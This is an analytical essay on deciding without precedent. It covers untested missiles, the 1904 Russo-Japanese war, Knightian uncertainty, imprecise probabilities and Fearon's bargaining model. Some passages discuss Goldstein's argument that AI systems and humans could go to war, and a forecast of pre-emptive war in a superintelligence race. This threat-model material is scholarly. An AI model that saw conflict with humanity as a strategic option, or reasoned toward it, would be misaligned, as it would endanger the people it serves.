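# Strategic Situations Without Precedent: Untested Weapons, First Encounters and the Limits of Modelling

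## What it means for a strategic situation to have no precedent

A strategic situation is one in which the result of each party's choice depends on what the others choose. War, deterrence and arms races are the usual examples. Most such situations resemble earlier ones, so planners rely on past experience, judging an army by its last campaign and a missile by its record in combat. A situation has no precedent when there is no such record for something that matters to the outcome. No two nuclear powers have fought a nuclear war, for instance, and nobody has fought a war against AI systems.

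For about a century, economists have studied how people decide when they do not know the odds. Political scientists study whether doubt about military strength makes war more or less likely. Two practical questions recur in this work. The first is how far careful modelling can replace missing observations. The second is whether capable decision-makers who lack observations hold back, or make a guess and then trust it.

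Advanced AI raises both questions again. Perry World House and RAND's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025) predicts that the race between the leading "AI powers", above all the United States and China, will intensify as artificial general intelligence (AGI, or AI with broadly human abilities) comes closer. In *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems*, Mitre (2025) told a US Senate subcommittee that a decisive "wonder weapon" might suddenly emerge from AGI. Nobody would have seen such a weapon in use.

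### Weapons, enemies and kinds of war

A planner can lack experience of a weapon, of an enemy, or of the kind of war in which the two will meet.

An untested capability is one that nobody has used in combat, so planners must infer its performance from trials, specifications and intelligence. On 7 May 2025 India struck targets in Pakistan, and Pakistan sent up Chinese-made J-10C fighters armed with the PL-15, a Chinese air-to-air missile. *How Pakistan shot down India's cutting-edge fighter using Chinese gear* (Shah and Patel, 2025) cites Indian officials as saying that the pilots of India's French-made Rafales believed the missile could reach only about 150 km, the widely cited range of its export version. The missile that hit a Rafale was fired from about 200 km away according to the Pakistani account, and from even farther according to the Indian one. The Modern War Institute at West Point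 describes the clash as possibly the first real-world test of the PL-15 and its European rival, the Meteor. Analysts who rated the Meteor higher had based their judgment on its ramjet motor.

An unfamiliar opponent is one whose forces a state has not met in battle. *Rationalist Explanations for War* (Fearon 1995) gives the example of Russia and Japan in 1904. Russian leaders thought they would almost certainly beat Japan, and most European observers agreed, but Japan won. Before the war, the Japanese chief of staff had put Japan's chances at fifty-fifty, provided that it attacked at once. Fearon calls the Japanese army "relatively untested", and among outsiders, mainly the British, Japan's recent allies, had a better idea of what it could do.

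A state can face unfamiliar conditions even against a familiar opponent. India and Pakistan had fought repeatedly before 2025, but Greg Bagwell, a retired British air marshal, told Shah and Patel that the May battle was the first big air contest of the modern era in which the weapons struck beyond visual range. Experts estimate that about 110 aircraft took part. Both sides stayed well inside their own airspace. The general staffs who drew up the war plans of 1914 also had to plan for unfamiliar conditions against familiar opponents, on a far larger scale.

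The philosopher Simon Goldstein argues that a war between AI systems and humans would combine all of these gaps. His *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* lists obstacles to forecasting such a war, starting with the difficulty of measuring what AI systems can do. There is also no track record of such wars. The fighting might be over information and networks more than territory, and biological and chemical weapons might have no effect on AI systems. These systems also often behave unpredictably outside the conditions in which their developers tested them.

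### Risk, uncertainty and reference classes

The standard vocabulary for gaps in precedent comes from the economist Frank Knight's *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit* (1921). Knight used "risk" for cases in which people know how outcomes are distributed across a group of similar instances, either by calculation, as with dice, or from statistics, as with insurance. He used "uncertainty" for cases in which nobody can form such a group, usually because the situation is "in a high degree unique". Later writers call this Knightian uncertainty, or ambiguity.

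A strategic situation is not without precedent merely because it is unique. If a known mechanism fixes the odds, they hold for one trial as well as for a thousand. A gambler who stakes a fortune on one spin of a fair roulette wheel faces risk in Knight's sense, even if nobody has ever staked so much. Few such mechanisms exist in war. An engineer can calculate roughly how far a rocket motor will carry a missile, but not whether the targeted pilot will turn away in time.

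People still produce numbers under uncertainty. Knight observed that someone facing a single decision expresses an opinion as so many successes in so many trials, then feels toward it as toward any other probability. The Japanese chief of staff's fifty-fifty estimate looks just like the odds on a coin toss, but it was one officer's judgement about a single war that had not yet happened.

A prior is the probability a person assigns before seeing the relevant data, such as an air force's estimate of a new missile's chance of hitting its target before anyone has fired one in combat. People usually base a prior on a reference class, a set of past cases they choose for the forecast. For China's PL-15 missile, the class might be earlier Chinese missiles, all radar-guided missiles, or all weapons that did well in trials, and each choice could give a different figure. Extrapolation means applying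 a pattern found in observed cases to conditions outside them, such as using test-range results to predict how a missile will perform in a night battle with a hundred aircraft and heavy jamming. Mathematicians and philosophers have proposed formal rules for setting a prior when there are no past cases, but they disagree about which to use.

Novelty comes in degrees, because every new case shares some features with old ones. Knight conceded that even true uncertainties show some tendency toward regularity when grouped by nearly any common element. An unprecedented war still involves supplies to move and governments that want something from it. The dispute is over how much can be inferred from such shared features, and the answer can differ between questions about the same case. Goldstein holds that the winner of a war between humans and AI systems would be unusually hard to predict, because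 so little carries over from earlier wars. Yet his argument that such a war is fairly likely rests partly on a pattern from earlier wars, in which rapid shifts of power led to fighting. His examples include Sparta's fear of Athens and, on one reading of 1914, Germany's fear of Russia. Perhaps the logic of bargaining carries over to new kinds of combatant better than facts about weapons do, but that is still an extrapolation. A reader could accept his claim about prediction while doubting his claim about likelihood.

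### What one side hides and what neither side knows

Suppose a general has test-fired a new missile and knows that it flies 200 km, while the enemy believes it flies 150 km. The range is private information, meaning that one side knows it and the other does not. The general could in principle correct the enemy's belief by disclosing the range, but has a reason to keep quiet, since an enemy who knew the true range would stay out of reach. The enemy also has a reason to doubt any announcement, since a general with a weaker missile might make the same claim.

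Suppose two generals face each other, and neither knows whether one side's missile will work at all once the other side jams its radar. Their ignorance is shared, so even if they opened every file to each other, they still would not know.

Fearon's theory is about private information. War destroys things of value, so there is normally a range of settlements, called the bargaining range, that both sides would prefer to fighting. In Fearon's illustration, two states are dividing $100, and either can choose to fight for the whole sum at a cost of $20 to each. If both put the odds at even, each expects $30 from fighting, and any split that gives both of them more than that is better than war. If each is sure of winning, each expects $80, and no split will satisfy both. Fearon, following the game theorist John Harsanyi, argues that two rational governments can hold such incompatible estimates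 only if they have different information, because rational agents with the same information should arrive at the same odds.

On this reasoning, shared ignorance should not cause war. Two generals who know equally little about the missile should give it the same chance of working, so a bargaining range remains. Goldstein raises this objection to his own argument, that victory might be hard to estimate "in the same way for both parties". He replies that humans and AI systems may analyse the same data by quite different methods, and that humans are likely to overrate their chances.

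The reply has some force for human rivals too. People who begin with different priors tend to converge as they learn from the same large record of past cases, but when there are no past cases, they have little else to go on. Fearon accepts that analysts with identical facts may reach different conclusions because the world is complex, but he classes this as bounded rationality (the limits on what real minds can work out) and leaves it outside the strictly rationalist account. That is a reasonable way to build a theory, but it sets aside a source of disagreement that probably matters most when there is no record to learn from.

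The field's usual vocabulary makes it easy to miss the distinction between asymmetric information and shared ignorance. *Information, Uncertainty, and War* (2017), a survey in the *Annual Review of Political Science*, treats "uncertainty" as another name for asymmetric information. In shared ignorance, neither side has the information, so there is no asymmetry.

Real cases mix private information with uncertainty that neither side can resolve. Much of the disagreement in 1904 came from Japanese private information. Japan had far better intelligence on Russian forces in Northeast Asia than Russia had on Japan's, and its leaders knew what a decade of military reform had achieved. Yet Japan's chief of staff still put the odds of victory at no better than even, and showing Russia Japan's files could not have removed that doubt. Similarly, in May 2025, China and Pakistan were better placed than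 India to know the range of the PL-15 missile. They had less evidence of how the whole system of fighters, missiles, surveillance aircraft and data links would perform under attack, since nobody had used integrated high-end Chinese hardware in combat before, as Harvard's Belfer Center notes.

### What more thinking cannot settle

Shared ignorance about an untried weapon is irreducible in the limited sense that further analysis of the existing evidence cannot remove it, though new observation may. Two generals could think about an untried missile for another year and learn nothing more about it, but they might learn a good deal from one firing against a jammed target. This ignorance differs from the ordinary chance of battle, such as weather or a lucky hit, which would remain after any number of wars.

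Planners often cannot tell beforehand which part of their uncertainty only a war could resolve. Shah and Patel's sources describe the Indian mistake about range as an intelligence failure, so better intelligence might have corrected it without any fighting. In other cases, planners could learn the answer only by fighting the war whose consequences are in doubt.

Even after a war, part of the question may remain open. The Wire's *Long-Range Export Version of Chinese Missile Led to Loss of Indian Aircraft* reports the assessment of the May battle in the International Institute for Strategic Studies' *Military Balance 2026*. The institute gives the manufacturer's range for the export missile as upwards of 145 km, but lists 190 km in its own chart. It could not say which missiles the Rafales were carrying, or whether their rules of engagement allowed them to fire. If they were not carrying the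 Meteor, the battle did not test it. Bagwell likewise thought the battle did not conclusively prove either Chinese or Western aircraft superior.

### Caution and confident extrapolation

Decision-makers who have no precedent can respond with caution or with confident extrapolation. A cautious government considers a wider range of outcomes, prefers steps it can reverse, and looks for new observations before it commits itself. Confident extrapolation means applying a pattern from known cases to the new one and acting as though the new case had supplied the evidence. Anyone who acts in a new situation has to extrapolate somehow, so the mistake is being too confident in the result.

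Psychologists use the term overprecision for holding an estimate with more certainty than the evidence supports. In *Are You Certain?*, Schub measured leaders' certainty in declassified documents on Cold War crises involving the United States. Schub argues that certainty about an opponent's military favours peace when the evidence warrants it, but not when it comes from overprecision.

Scholars disagree about how states respond to uncertainty about the outcome of a war. In *How Uncertainty about War Outcomes Affects War Onset*, Bas and Schub (2016) describe some work that expects this uncertainty to cause wars through miscalculation and other work that expects it to keep the peace by making states cautious. Their own theory is that states are, on average, prudent.

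But caution does not always lead to peace, because waiting may be the option with unknown consequences. The Japanese, who soberly estimated their odds as even, attacked in 1904. The Russians were confident and did not want to fight, but they showed their confidence by refusing to make concessions. The US National Security Strategy of 2002 turned the point about waiting into doctrine. It stated that a greater threat means a greater "risk of inaction", and so a stronger case for striking first "even if uncertainty remains" about when and where the enemy will attack (quoted in PBS 2002).

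The essay *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?* applies Fearon's theory to states racing toward artificial superintelligence and finds a significant risk of pre-emptive war before one of them develops it. It puts more weight on commitment problems, in which neither side can trust the other to keep a bargain, than on private information. A government that cannot tell what its rival's new system will be able to do might well regard an early war as the more predictable course. Whether a state fought is therefore poor evidence of its leaders' caution, and the range of outcomes they considered and how sure they were are better evidence.

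### The kinds of evidence

Every source of evidence on these questions records or assumes something about known conditions, so applying it to a case that has not happened takes a further inference, larger for some sources than for others. Probability and bargaining theory show what follows if the players are rational in a defined sense, but real governments may not be. Statistical studies cover many states, but they need a measurable proxy for uncertainty, and Bas and Schub call the existing ones, such as the balance of power, imprecise. Historical cases show what leaders believed at the time, but they are few, and historians study them knowing how each one ended.

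Weapon tests provide real observations of the hardware, but usually without an enemy trying to defeat it. War games include an enemy, but their rules come from the designers' assumptions. This matters most for nuclear weapons. *Politically unthinkable* points out that nuclear war plans and procurement both rest on scenarios. The article examines American debates about a Soviet first strike and finds that purely technical criticism of the scenarios has limits. It argues that scenario designers should include political factors observable in actual crises and wars involving nuclear states.

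Cyber operations are a rare case of a new class of weapon with a wartime record, so researchers can check earlier forecasts against what happened, although the lessons may not hold for other weapons. Experiments on people can isolate a single cause, but the stakes are far lower than in war. Researchers can repeat experiments on AI agents thousands of times and arrange as many first meetings as they like, but it is uncertain how well the results apply to governments, or even to the next generation of AI models.

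## What probability theory can say when there are no past cases

An air force that has never fired its new missile at an enemy must still decide whether to rely on it. Statisticians, economists and philosophers have argued for a century about whether a probability means anything for an event with no past cases. Bayesians hold that a rational person has a probability for every unknown and revises it by a fixed rule as evidence arrives. Knight and those who followed him hold that some ignorance cannot be expressed as a single probability.

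### Probabilities as betting odds

Frank Ramsey and Bruno de Finetti, working separately in the 1920s and 1930s, defined a person's probability by the bets that person would accept, a definition that doesn't require past cases. On the account in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014), your probability that the missile will work is 0.7 if you would be equally willing to buy or sell, for 70 cents, a ticket that pays $1 if it works.

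This definition leads to an argument that the prices must obey the laws of probability. Suppose an analyst would pay 60 cents for a $1 ticket on the missile working and another 60 cents for a $1 ticket on it failing. Someone could sell the analyst both for $1.20. Exactly one ticket will pay, so the analyst loses 20 cents whatever happens. Philosophers call this a Dutch book. The statistician Leonard Savage reached a similar result in 1954 without using betting prices. He proved that a person whose choices obey a short list of axioms chooses as though each event had one probability, and picks the option with the highest expected utility (the average value of its outcomes, weighted by probability).

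Neither argument shows which number is right. An analyst who gives the missile a 90% chance is as safe from a Dutch book as one who gives it 10%. The betting argument also assumes that everyone has a single price at which they would either buy or sell a bet. An analyst who would buy the ticket for at most 20 cents and sell it for at least 70 cents has no single probability, yet no bookmaker can guarantee a profit from that analyst either. The philosopher Bradley, whose doctoral thesis criticises Dutch book arguments, prefers to represent belief by a set of probabilities.

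### Two analysts and one missile

Suppose two analysts are judging the reliability of a new missile, which then passes every test. Each describes their initial opinion with a Beta distribution, a curve over the numbers from 0 to 1 with two parameters, *a* and *b*, and a mean of *a*/(*a*+*b*). After each test, a Bayesian adds 1 to *a* for a success or 1 to *b* for a failure. The neutral analyst starts with Beta(1,1), which treats every reliability as equally plausible. The sceptic starts with Beta(1,9), as if the neutral analyst had already seen eight failures.

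| Tests, all successful | Neutral analyst's mean | Sceptic's mean | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.40 |
| 2 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| 10 | 0.92 | 0.55 | 0.37 |
| 100 | 0.99 | 0.92 | 0.07 |

The first two successes widen the gap between the analysts' estimates, although both analysts have updated correctly. After ten straight successes, the gap is almost the same size as at the start, and the estimates come within 0.10 of each other only after about 70. So two governments with these priors could share every test report and still bargain from very different estimates.

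The neutral analyst's column follows Laplace's rule of succession. Under a uniform prior, the probability of success on the next trial after *s* successes in *n* trials is (*s*+1)/(*n*+2). With no trials, the rule gives one half, which comes entirely from the decision to spread belief evenly.

The result also depends on which quantity the analyst spreads belief over. Chandler points out in *Subjective Probabilities Need Not Be Sharp* that an even spread over a quantity is uneven over its inverse. The inverse of reliability is the average number of missiles needed per success. The neutral analyst, who spreads belief evenly over reliability, thinks there is a 50% chance that this number is above two. A colleague could claim to be just as neutral while spreading belief evenly from 1 to 100 missiles per success, and would be 99% sure that the number is above two.

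Another rule, the rule of three, needs no prior. If the missile fails with probability *p*, the chance of *n* successes in a row is (1−*p*) to the power *n*. Setting that equal to 0.05 and solving for *p* gives a 95% upper bound on the failure rate of roughly 3/*n*. The bound is about 30% after ten tests without a failure (26% by the exact formula) and about 3% after a hundred. Getting it below one in a thousand takes about 3,000 such tests, more than most real test series could supply. With no tests, the bound is 100%. The rule also assumes that the tests are a fair sample of the conditions that matter, so a hundred successful flights over a range without jamming are weak evidence about the failure rate under jamming.

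### The case against a single number

Knight separated risk from uncertainty, and he also held that someone facing uncertainty makes two judgements. A manufacturer deciding whether to enlarge a factory estimates how the expansion will turn out and then how far to trust that estimate. Knight insisted that action depends on both.

In the same year, 1921, John Maynard Keynes drew a related distinction between the probability of a conclusion and the weight of the argument for it. New evidence can raise or lower the probability, but it always adds to the weight. A coin that has landed heads in about half of a hundred tosses and a coin that nobody has tossed may both have a 0.5 probability of heads, but only the first probability has much weight behind it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Historical appendix*, Keynes also thought that some pairs of probabilities cannot be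 ranked. In a 1937 article, he wrote that "we simply do not know" about matters that are really uncertain, and gave the prospect of a European war as an example.

Daniel Ellsberg, then an analyst at RAND, turned the objection into a choice anyone can try. In his *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms* (1961), an urn holds 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow in an unknown mix. Most people would rather bet $100 on red than on black, which implies that red is more likely than black. Most would also rather bet on "black or yellow" than on "red or yellow". Since yellow wins either of those bets, this preference implies that black is more likely than red, so no set of probabilities fits both choices.

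The two choices violate Savage's axiom, the sure-thing principle. Within each pair, both bets pay the same if yellow is drawn (nothing in the first pair, $100 in the second), so yellow should not affect the choice. People prefer the bets with known probabilities, one third for red and two thirds for "black or yellow". Economists call this ambiguity aversion. Ellsberg thought that an unfamiliar opponent's tactics would produce it too.

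Ellsberg had only questioned people informally, but some of them, including Savage, kept to their choices after studying how those choices conflicted with the axioms. Many later experiments found the same pattern, though the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that some suggest it is less common than economists assumed. The encyclopedia also reports a rival explanation, which is that people suspect anyone who offers a bet has rigged it. That suspicion is often correct for a planner facing an enemy, and a Bayesian can account for it with an ordinary probability. Ellsberg's urn is good evidence that people do not always behave as Savage's axioms require, but weaker evidence that the axioms are wrong about how people should choose.

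Savage also thought the theory had limits. He contrasted two proverbs, "look before you leap" and "you can cross that bridge when you come to it". Full Bayesian planning follows the first. The planner lists every possible state of the world, works out what each action would lead to in each state, and chooses one plan to cover them all. Savage thought this was reasonable only in "small worlds" that are simple enough for such a list, and ridiculous as a method for the whole of life. A missile trial that ends in a hit or a miss is close to a small world, but a first war with a new enemy has too many possible states to list.

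In *Radical Uncertainty* (2020), the economists John Kay and Mervyn King discuss the American raid on Osama bin Laden's compound in 2011. Before the raid, President Obama heard estimates of the chance that bin Laden was there, ranging from well under 50% to 95%. He called it a coin flip and ordered the raid. Kay and King think he was right to treat the numbers as a sign that nobody knew. They argue that in such cases leaders should ask what is going on and look for a plan that holds up under several answers. As a Bayesian would point out, Obama still had to judge the chance good enough to justify the danger, though he did not need a precise figure to do so.

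### Why a model cannot replace observations

If past cases are missing, a planner may hope that a better model will fill the gap. A result from information theory, the data-processing inequality, limits that hope. Let X be the truth a planner wants to know, Y the data that bear on it, and Z anything computed from the data alone. Then Z can hold no more information about X than Y does:

I(X; Z) ≤ I(X; Y)

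Here I is the mutual information, which measures how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. Suppose engineers build a simulator from ten test flights and run it ten thousand times. The extra runs show more precisely what the simulator predicts, but they give no new information about the missile.

Models that fit all the data can also disagree outside it. Suppose tests at jamming levels (*x*) of 1, 2 and 3 produce misses of 1, 2 and 3 metres. The formula *miss = x* fits perfectly, and so does *miss = x + (x−1)(x−2)(x−3)*. At level 5, the first predicts a miss of 5 metres and the second 29. Most engineers would choose the simpler formula, and they would often be right, but the three test results don't favour it over the other.

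Defenders of modelling have two good replies. One is that the relevant data include far more than the tests of one weapon. Physical laws summarise a huge number of observations, and engineers can apply them in new conditions. Astronauts first flew around the Moon in 1968 on a path calculated from laws that astronomers had tested for centuries. Knight noted that weight and inertia are the same in living things as in lifeless ones, but doubted that the quality of being alive is the same in any two kinds of living thing. Similarly, a modeller can use a missile's drag on the test range to predict its drag in battle with some confidence, but an enemy pilot's reaction is much harder to predict from tests.

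The other reply is that the inequality gives only an upper limit, and analysts usually fall well short of it. On the night before the space shuttle *Challenger* launched in January 1986, engineers and managers argued about whether cold would damage the rubber seals in its boosters. They compared temperatures only for the earlier flights that had damaged seals, and saw no clear pattern. The presidential commission on the accident later added the flights without damage, which showed that seals had been damaged on only 3 of 20 flights at 66°F or above, but on all four at 63°F or below. No shuttle had launched in weather as cold as the next morning's, so some extrapolation was unavoidable, but the existing flight records already gave reason to expect damage in the cold.

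### Deciding with a set of priors

If the evidence does not single out one prior, a planner can keep several, which is the idea behind imprecise probabilities. The resulting range of probabilities moves as evidence accumulates and eventually narrows. Under the two missile analysts' priors and those between them, the missile's chance of working ranges from 0.10 to 0.50 before any tests, from 0.55 to 0.92 after ten successes, and from 0.92 to 0.99 after a hundred.

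The planner then needs a rule for choosing. Gilboa and Schmeidler (1986), in *Maxmin Expected Utility with a Non-Unique Prior* (published in a journal in 1989), start from Ellsberg's urn. They suppose that a person with too little information to form one prior considers a set of them, judges each option by its lowest expected utility under any prior in the set, and picks the option whose lowest expected utility is highest. They prove that anyone whose preferences satisfy certain axioms behaves as though following this rule. One axiom is a taste for hedging: someone who is indifferent between two bets likes a mixture of them at least as much as either.

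Suppose relying on the missile is worth 100 if it works and −60 if it fails, and doing without it is worth 0. Before any tests, relying on it has an expected value of 20 under the neutral analyst's prior and −44 under the sceptic's, so a maxmin planner does without the missile. After ten successes, the expected value is 28 even under the sceptic's prior, so the planner relies on it. *Should you go with your best guess?*, an essay critical of precise Bayesianism, describes a less decisive rule called maximality, under which one option beats another only if it does better under every prior in the set. Before the tests, neither option beats the other, so maximality does not decide between them.

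### Pessimism, reversals and refused bets

Critics of maxmin say it is too pessimistic, because a single extreme prior can determine the decision. Suppose a third analyst joins with Beta(1,99), a mean of 0.01. After ten straight successes this analyst's estimate is only 0.10, and the maxmin planner must still reject the missile. If the planner admits every possible prior, the range of estimates stays at 0 to 1 however many tests succeed, a problem philosophers call belief inertia. So somebody has to decide which priors are reasonable, and that choice has much the same effect as choosing a single prior.

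Ellsberg proposed a milder rule, which mixes the best estimate with the worst reasonable one and gives the best estimate more weight as confidence in it grows. Suppose winning a bet on the urn is worth 6. A bet on red is always worth 2. A bet on black is worth 2 on the best estimate and 0 on the worst, so it scores 0.5 when the best estimate gets a quarter of the weight and 1.5 when it gets three quarters. Ellsberg imagined a Bayesian complaining that this counts the bad possibilities twice, since the best estimate already includes them. He replied that the rule leads people to choices that do not depend much on a shaky estimate. He admitted that it also favours familiar strategies, even very risky ones, and that confidence in the familiar may be an illusion.

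Maxmin can also lead to reckless choices, because it guards against unknown odds rather than bad outcomes. The AI safety researcher Nate Soares, in *Knightian uncertainty* (2014), imagines a player facing one of two boxes without knowing which. In either box, drawer A holds a gamble with a 99% chance of losing $1,000 and a 1% chance of winning a very large prize. The gamble's average value is $3 in the first box and $5 in the second. Drawer B holds a certain $2 in the first box and a certain $10 in the second. A's worst average is $3 and B's is $2, so a maxmin player who counts in dollars picks A and almost always loses $1,000.

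It can also lead people to reverse their own plans. Before the draw from Ellsberg's urn, a maxmin player prefers a bet on "black or yellow", which has a known chance of two thirds, to one on "red or yellow", whose chance could be as low as one third. If the player then learns that the ball is not yellow, the first bet becomes a bet on black, with a chance between 0 and two thirds, and the second becomes a bet on red, with a chance of at least one third. The player now prefers the second bet. If the ball is yellow, both bets win, so the player can expect either to regret the original choice or not to care about it. Committing to the plan in advance prevents the switch, but a government in a crisis may find that hard.

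New information can widen a range of probabilities. Suppose an informant of unknown honesty reports that a fair coin landed heads. The probability of heads was exactly one half before the report, but afterwards it could be anything from 0, if the informant always lies, to 1, if the informant never lies. A report of tails would have had the same effect. Philosophers call this dilation, and they disagree about whether it is a flaw in the theory or a reasonable description of a confusing report.

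The philosopher Adam Elga raised the problem of refused bets. One bet on a coin of unknown bias loses $10 on heads and wins $15 on tails, and a second does the reverse. Someone who judges each bet alone by its worst case refuses both, although taking both guarantees a profit of $5. Chandler and others replied that some rules for imprecise probabilities forbid refusing both, and Elga accepted the correction. A maxmin player who knows that the second bet is coming also accepts both, so this problem mainly affects people who do not know what they will face next.

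Soares illustrates the problem with a tennis match that has already finished. If your probability that Anabel won is either 0 or 1 and you cannot say which, under maxmin you would refuse a bet on either player, even at a billion to one. In Gilboa and Schmeidler's framework, you can avoid this by tossing a coin to choose the player, which guarantees an even chance of winning whoever won the match. An equivalent is harder to find in war, because a general can rarely hedge between two campaigns.

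### Holding a prior loosely

Soares thinks a Bayesian can be cautious without any new rule, because caution belongs in the utilities. He would refuse to stake a million dollars on a coin toss for slightly more than double his money, because losing a million would hurt more than winning a million would help. If offered one such bet on heads and another on tails, he would take both, because together they guarantee a one-dollar profit. For imprecise beliefs, he recommends widening the error bars, expecting to be surprised, and still acting on the best estimate, since doing nothing is also a choice.

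A Bayesian can use a Beta distribution to express both an estimate of a probability and how easily evidence should change it. Beta(1,1) and Beta(100,100) both have a mean of 0.50, but ten straight successes raise the first mean to 0.92 and the second only to 0.52. A single test would move the first to 0.67 or 0.33 and barely change the second, so a planner who starts with Beta(1,1) has more reason to run a test before committing.

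That answers much but not all of Keynes's point about weight. If no test is possible and the planner must choose now, both priors give the same expected value, so a Bayesian has no reason to prefer the well-supported 0.50. The two sides mainly disagree about whether such a reason exists, and I doubt that mathematics alone can settle it. When testing is possible, they often agree in practice that the planner should run the test before deciding.

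### Outcomes nobody has listed

All of these methods, including maxmin, start from a list of possible outcomes. Economists call it unawareness when something is missing from the list. Knight had something similar in mind in 1921, when he wrote of events so revolutionary and unexpected that failing to foresee them hardly counts as an error of judgement.

A probability estimate can leave out an important outcome that the analyst never listed. The American Sidewinder missile was first used in combat over the Taiwan Strait in 1958. By the usual account, one stuck in a Chinese fighter without exploding, the pilot landed, and Soviet engineers copied it. An analyst who had listed only hits and misses could have estimated the hit rate perfectly and still left out the capture of the missile, one of the most important results of the battle.

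A Bayesian analyst can set aside some probability, say 5%, for "something else". This is better than setting aside nothing, because Bayesian updating can never raise a probability of zero. But the 5% is hard to update, because the analyst would have to say how likely each test result would be if "something else" were true, and nobody can say that about an outcome they have not thought of. Nor can the analyst say how good or bad that outcome would be. A planner can still follow the proverb Savage cites, "cross that bridge when you come to it", and hold back enough money, time and forces to deal with an unforeseen outcome.

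## Theory: whether uncertainty about military strength deters or invites attack

Uncertainty about who would win a war can lead a government to hold back from attacking or to attack sooner. Most political scientists who study this choice start from Fearon's 1995 bargaining model. Small changes in the model's assumptions determine whether the same uncertainty makes war less likely or more likely.

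### A prize, a chance and two costs

Suppose A and B both claim a territory worth 1. They can split it, with A taking a share *x* and B the rest, or fight, with the winner taking everything. A wins with probability *p*. Fighting itself causes losses of *a* for A and *b* for B, measured on the same scale as the territory.

Fighting is worth *p* − *a* to A, so A will accept any share at least that large. It is worth 1 − *p* − *b* to B, so B will let A have anything up to *p* + *b*. The bargaining range lies between those limits, and its width is *a* + *b* whatever the value of *p*. If A grows stronger, the range moves in A's favour but does not shrink. According to an essay from IGCC (2025), the University of California's institute on global conflict, power likewise affects who gains more from a settlement, but not the probability of war.

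In the model, the two sides can divide the prize and neither likes gambling for its own sake. Fearon thinks both assumptions usually hold. Rivals can even share an indivisible prize by taking turns or drawing lots, as Mafia bosses have apparently done with construction contracts.

Now suppose the two sides disagree. If B thinks A's chance is *q* rather than *p*, B will concede only up to *q* + *b*. A deal then exists only if

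*p* − *q* ≤ *a* + *b*

The gap between the two estimates must be no larger than both sides' combined costs of war. The table shows three cases in which war costs each side 0.1.

| Beliefs about A's chance of winning | Least A will accept | Most B will concede | Possible settlements |
|---|---|---|---|
| A believes 0.7, B believes 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.5 | None |
| Both believe 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.4 to 0.6 |
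| Both know only that it is between 0.3 and 0.7, and each assumes its own worst case | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.2 to 0.8 |

In the last case, A plans as though its chance of winning were 0.3, and B plans as though A's chance were 0.7. The figures they use are further apart than in the first case, but the range of possible settlements widens because each side is pessimistic about its own chances. The peaceful result depends on this maxmin reasoning. If both planners averaged over the possibilities, they would use 0.5 and have only the settlements from 0.4 to 0.6. If both assumed the best, no settlement would be possible, because A would demand 0.6 and B would concede only 0.4. An optimistic planner and a pessimistic one could still reach a deal.

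New military technology can also widen the bargaining range even when neither side doubts the odds. Fearon considers weapons that make total victory and total defeat more likely and a stalemate less likely. States that care most about survival would accept worse settlements to avoid such a war, though this result depends on their being risk-averse.

### When waiting is the uncertain option

Pessimistic planners keep the peace because the outcome of a settlement is certain, unlike that of a war. If going to war now is the more predictable option, the same reasoning can favour attack.

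Suppose A and B are evenly matched this year, but each is building an untried weapon, and next year A's chance of winning a war could be anything from 0.1 to 0.9. A tenth of the territory's value comes from this year and the rest from later years. If nobody attacks, next year's odds will decide how the two sides divide the value of those later years. Attacking now is worth 0.4 to A. Waiting is worth about 0.5 if A expects the odds to stay even, so a planner who acts on the average waits. But in the worst case, A would get only a tenth of the later years' value. Waiting would then be worth just 0.19 even if B gave up all of this year's value, so a maxmin planner, who chooses the option with the best worst case, attacks. B faces the same figures, so a maxmin planner on that side would attack too.

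Both sides would sign a treaty that permanently fixed an even split, since it would guarantee each of them 0.5. But they face a commitment problem, since nobody can enforce the treaty and next year's stronger side will want new terms. In Fearon's account of preventive war, a declining state attacks because it fears the peace it will have to accept later, not a later attack. His states can foresee the shift in power, whereas worst-case planners can fight even when the expected shift is zero.

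A first-strike advantage also narrows the range of agreements both sides would accept. Suppose A would win with probability 0.65 if it attacked first and 0.35 if B did. A would then need at least 0.55 of what is in dispute not to attack, and B would concede at most 0.45, so no agreement would be self-enforcing. If the weapon is untested, both sides must guess at these figures. A's planners have less reason to strike first if they assume the worst about how their own attack would perform, but more reason if they assume the worst about what B's would do to them.

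Fearon doubts that first-strike advantages often cause war on their own. He finds that even in July 1914, leaders with extreme views about striking first did not think that one side would always want to attack, and he notes that they had all lived at peace with the same military technology. States facing a weapon that appeared last month have no similar record of peace to reassure them.

### Two optimists

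The historian Geoffrey Blainey argued that wars usually begin when two nations disagree about their relative strength. Fey and Ramsay (2007) argue in *Mutual Optimism and War* that such disagreement cannot explain a war between rational governments, because each side should learn from the other's willingness to fight.

They illustrate the argument with a dice game. Alice and Bob each roll a die and see only their own number. If both agree to play, the higher number wins, and each pays a small fee. Looking only at her own die, Alice would play with a 4, 5 or 6. But Bob would do the same, so if he agrees to play, he has at least a 4, and Alice's 4 can do no better than tie. She should therefore play only with a 5 or a 6. Bob can work this out too, so a 5 can also do no better than tie. That leaves only the sixes, and two sixes tie, so the players would pay the fee for nothing and neither agrees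 to play, whatever they roll.

The theorem behind the game covers almost any private information the two governments might have, and it still holds if they make some errors, such as habitually ignoring bad news. It also needs some strong assumptions. The governments must start from the same prior. War must occur only if both stand firm, so that either can get a settlement by backing down, and the terms of that settlement must not depend on which one backs down.

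Slantchev and Tarar (2011), in *Mutual Optimism as a Rationalist Explanation of War*, object that this lets one side impose peace on the other. They imagine two evenly matched states for which war would cost 0.25 each. The available settlement gives one state 0.8 and the other 0.2. The second state would get 0.25 by fighting, but its rival can hold it to 0.2 by choosing to negotiate. Both states are fully informed, so the peace does not result from corrected optimism.

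In Slantchev and Tarar's own model, state A makes a single offer, and state B accepts it or fights. Suppose again that war costs each side 0.1. B knows whether its chance of winning is 0.7 or 0.4, and A thinks the two equally likely. A could offer 0.6, which even a strong B would accept, and keep 0.4. Or it could offer 0.3, which only a weak B would accept. The low offer gives A 0.7 if B is weak and a war worth 0.2 if B is strong, an average of 0.45. So A makes the low offer, accepting a 50% chance of war for an expected gain of 0.05. It would offer 0.6 only if it thought B more than 60% likely to be strong. War breaks out exactly when A is hopeful enough to make the low offer and B is strong, which Slantchev and Tarar take as a definition of mutual optimism.

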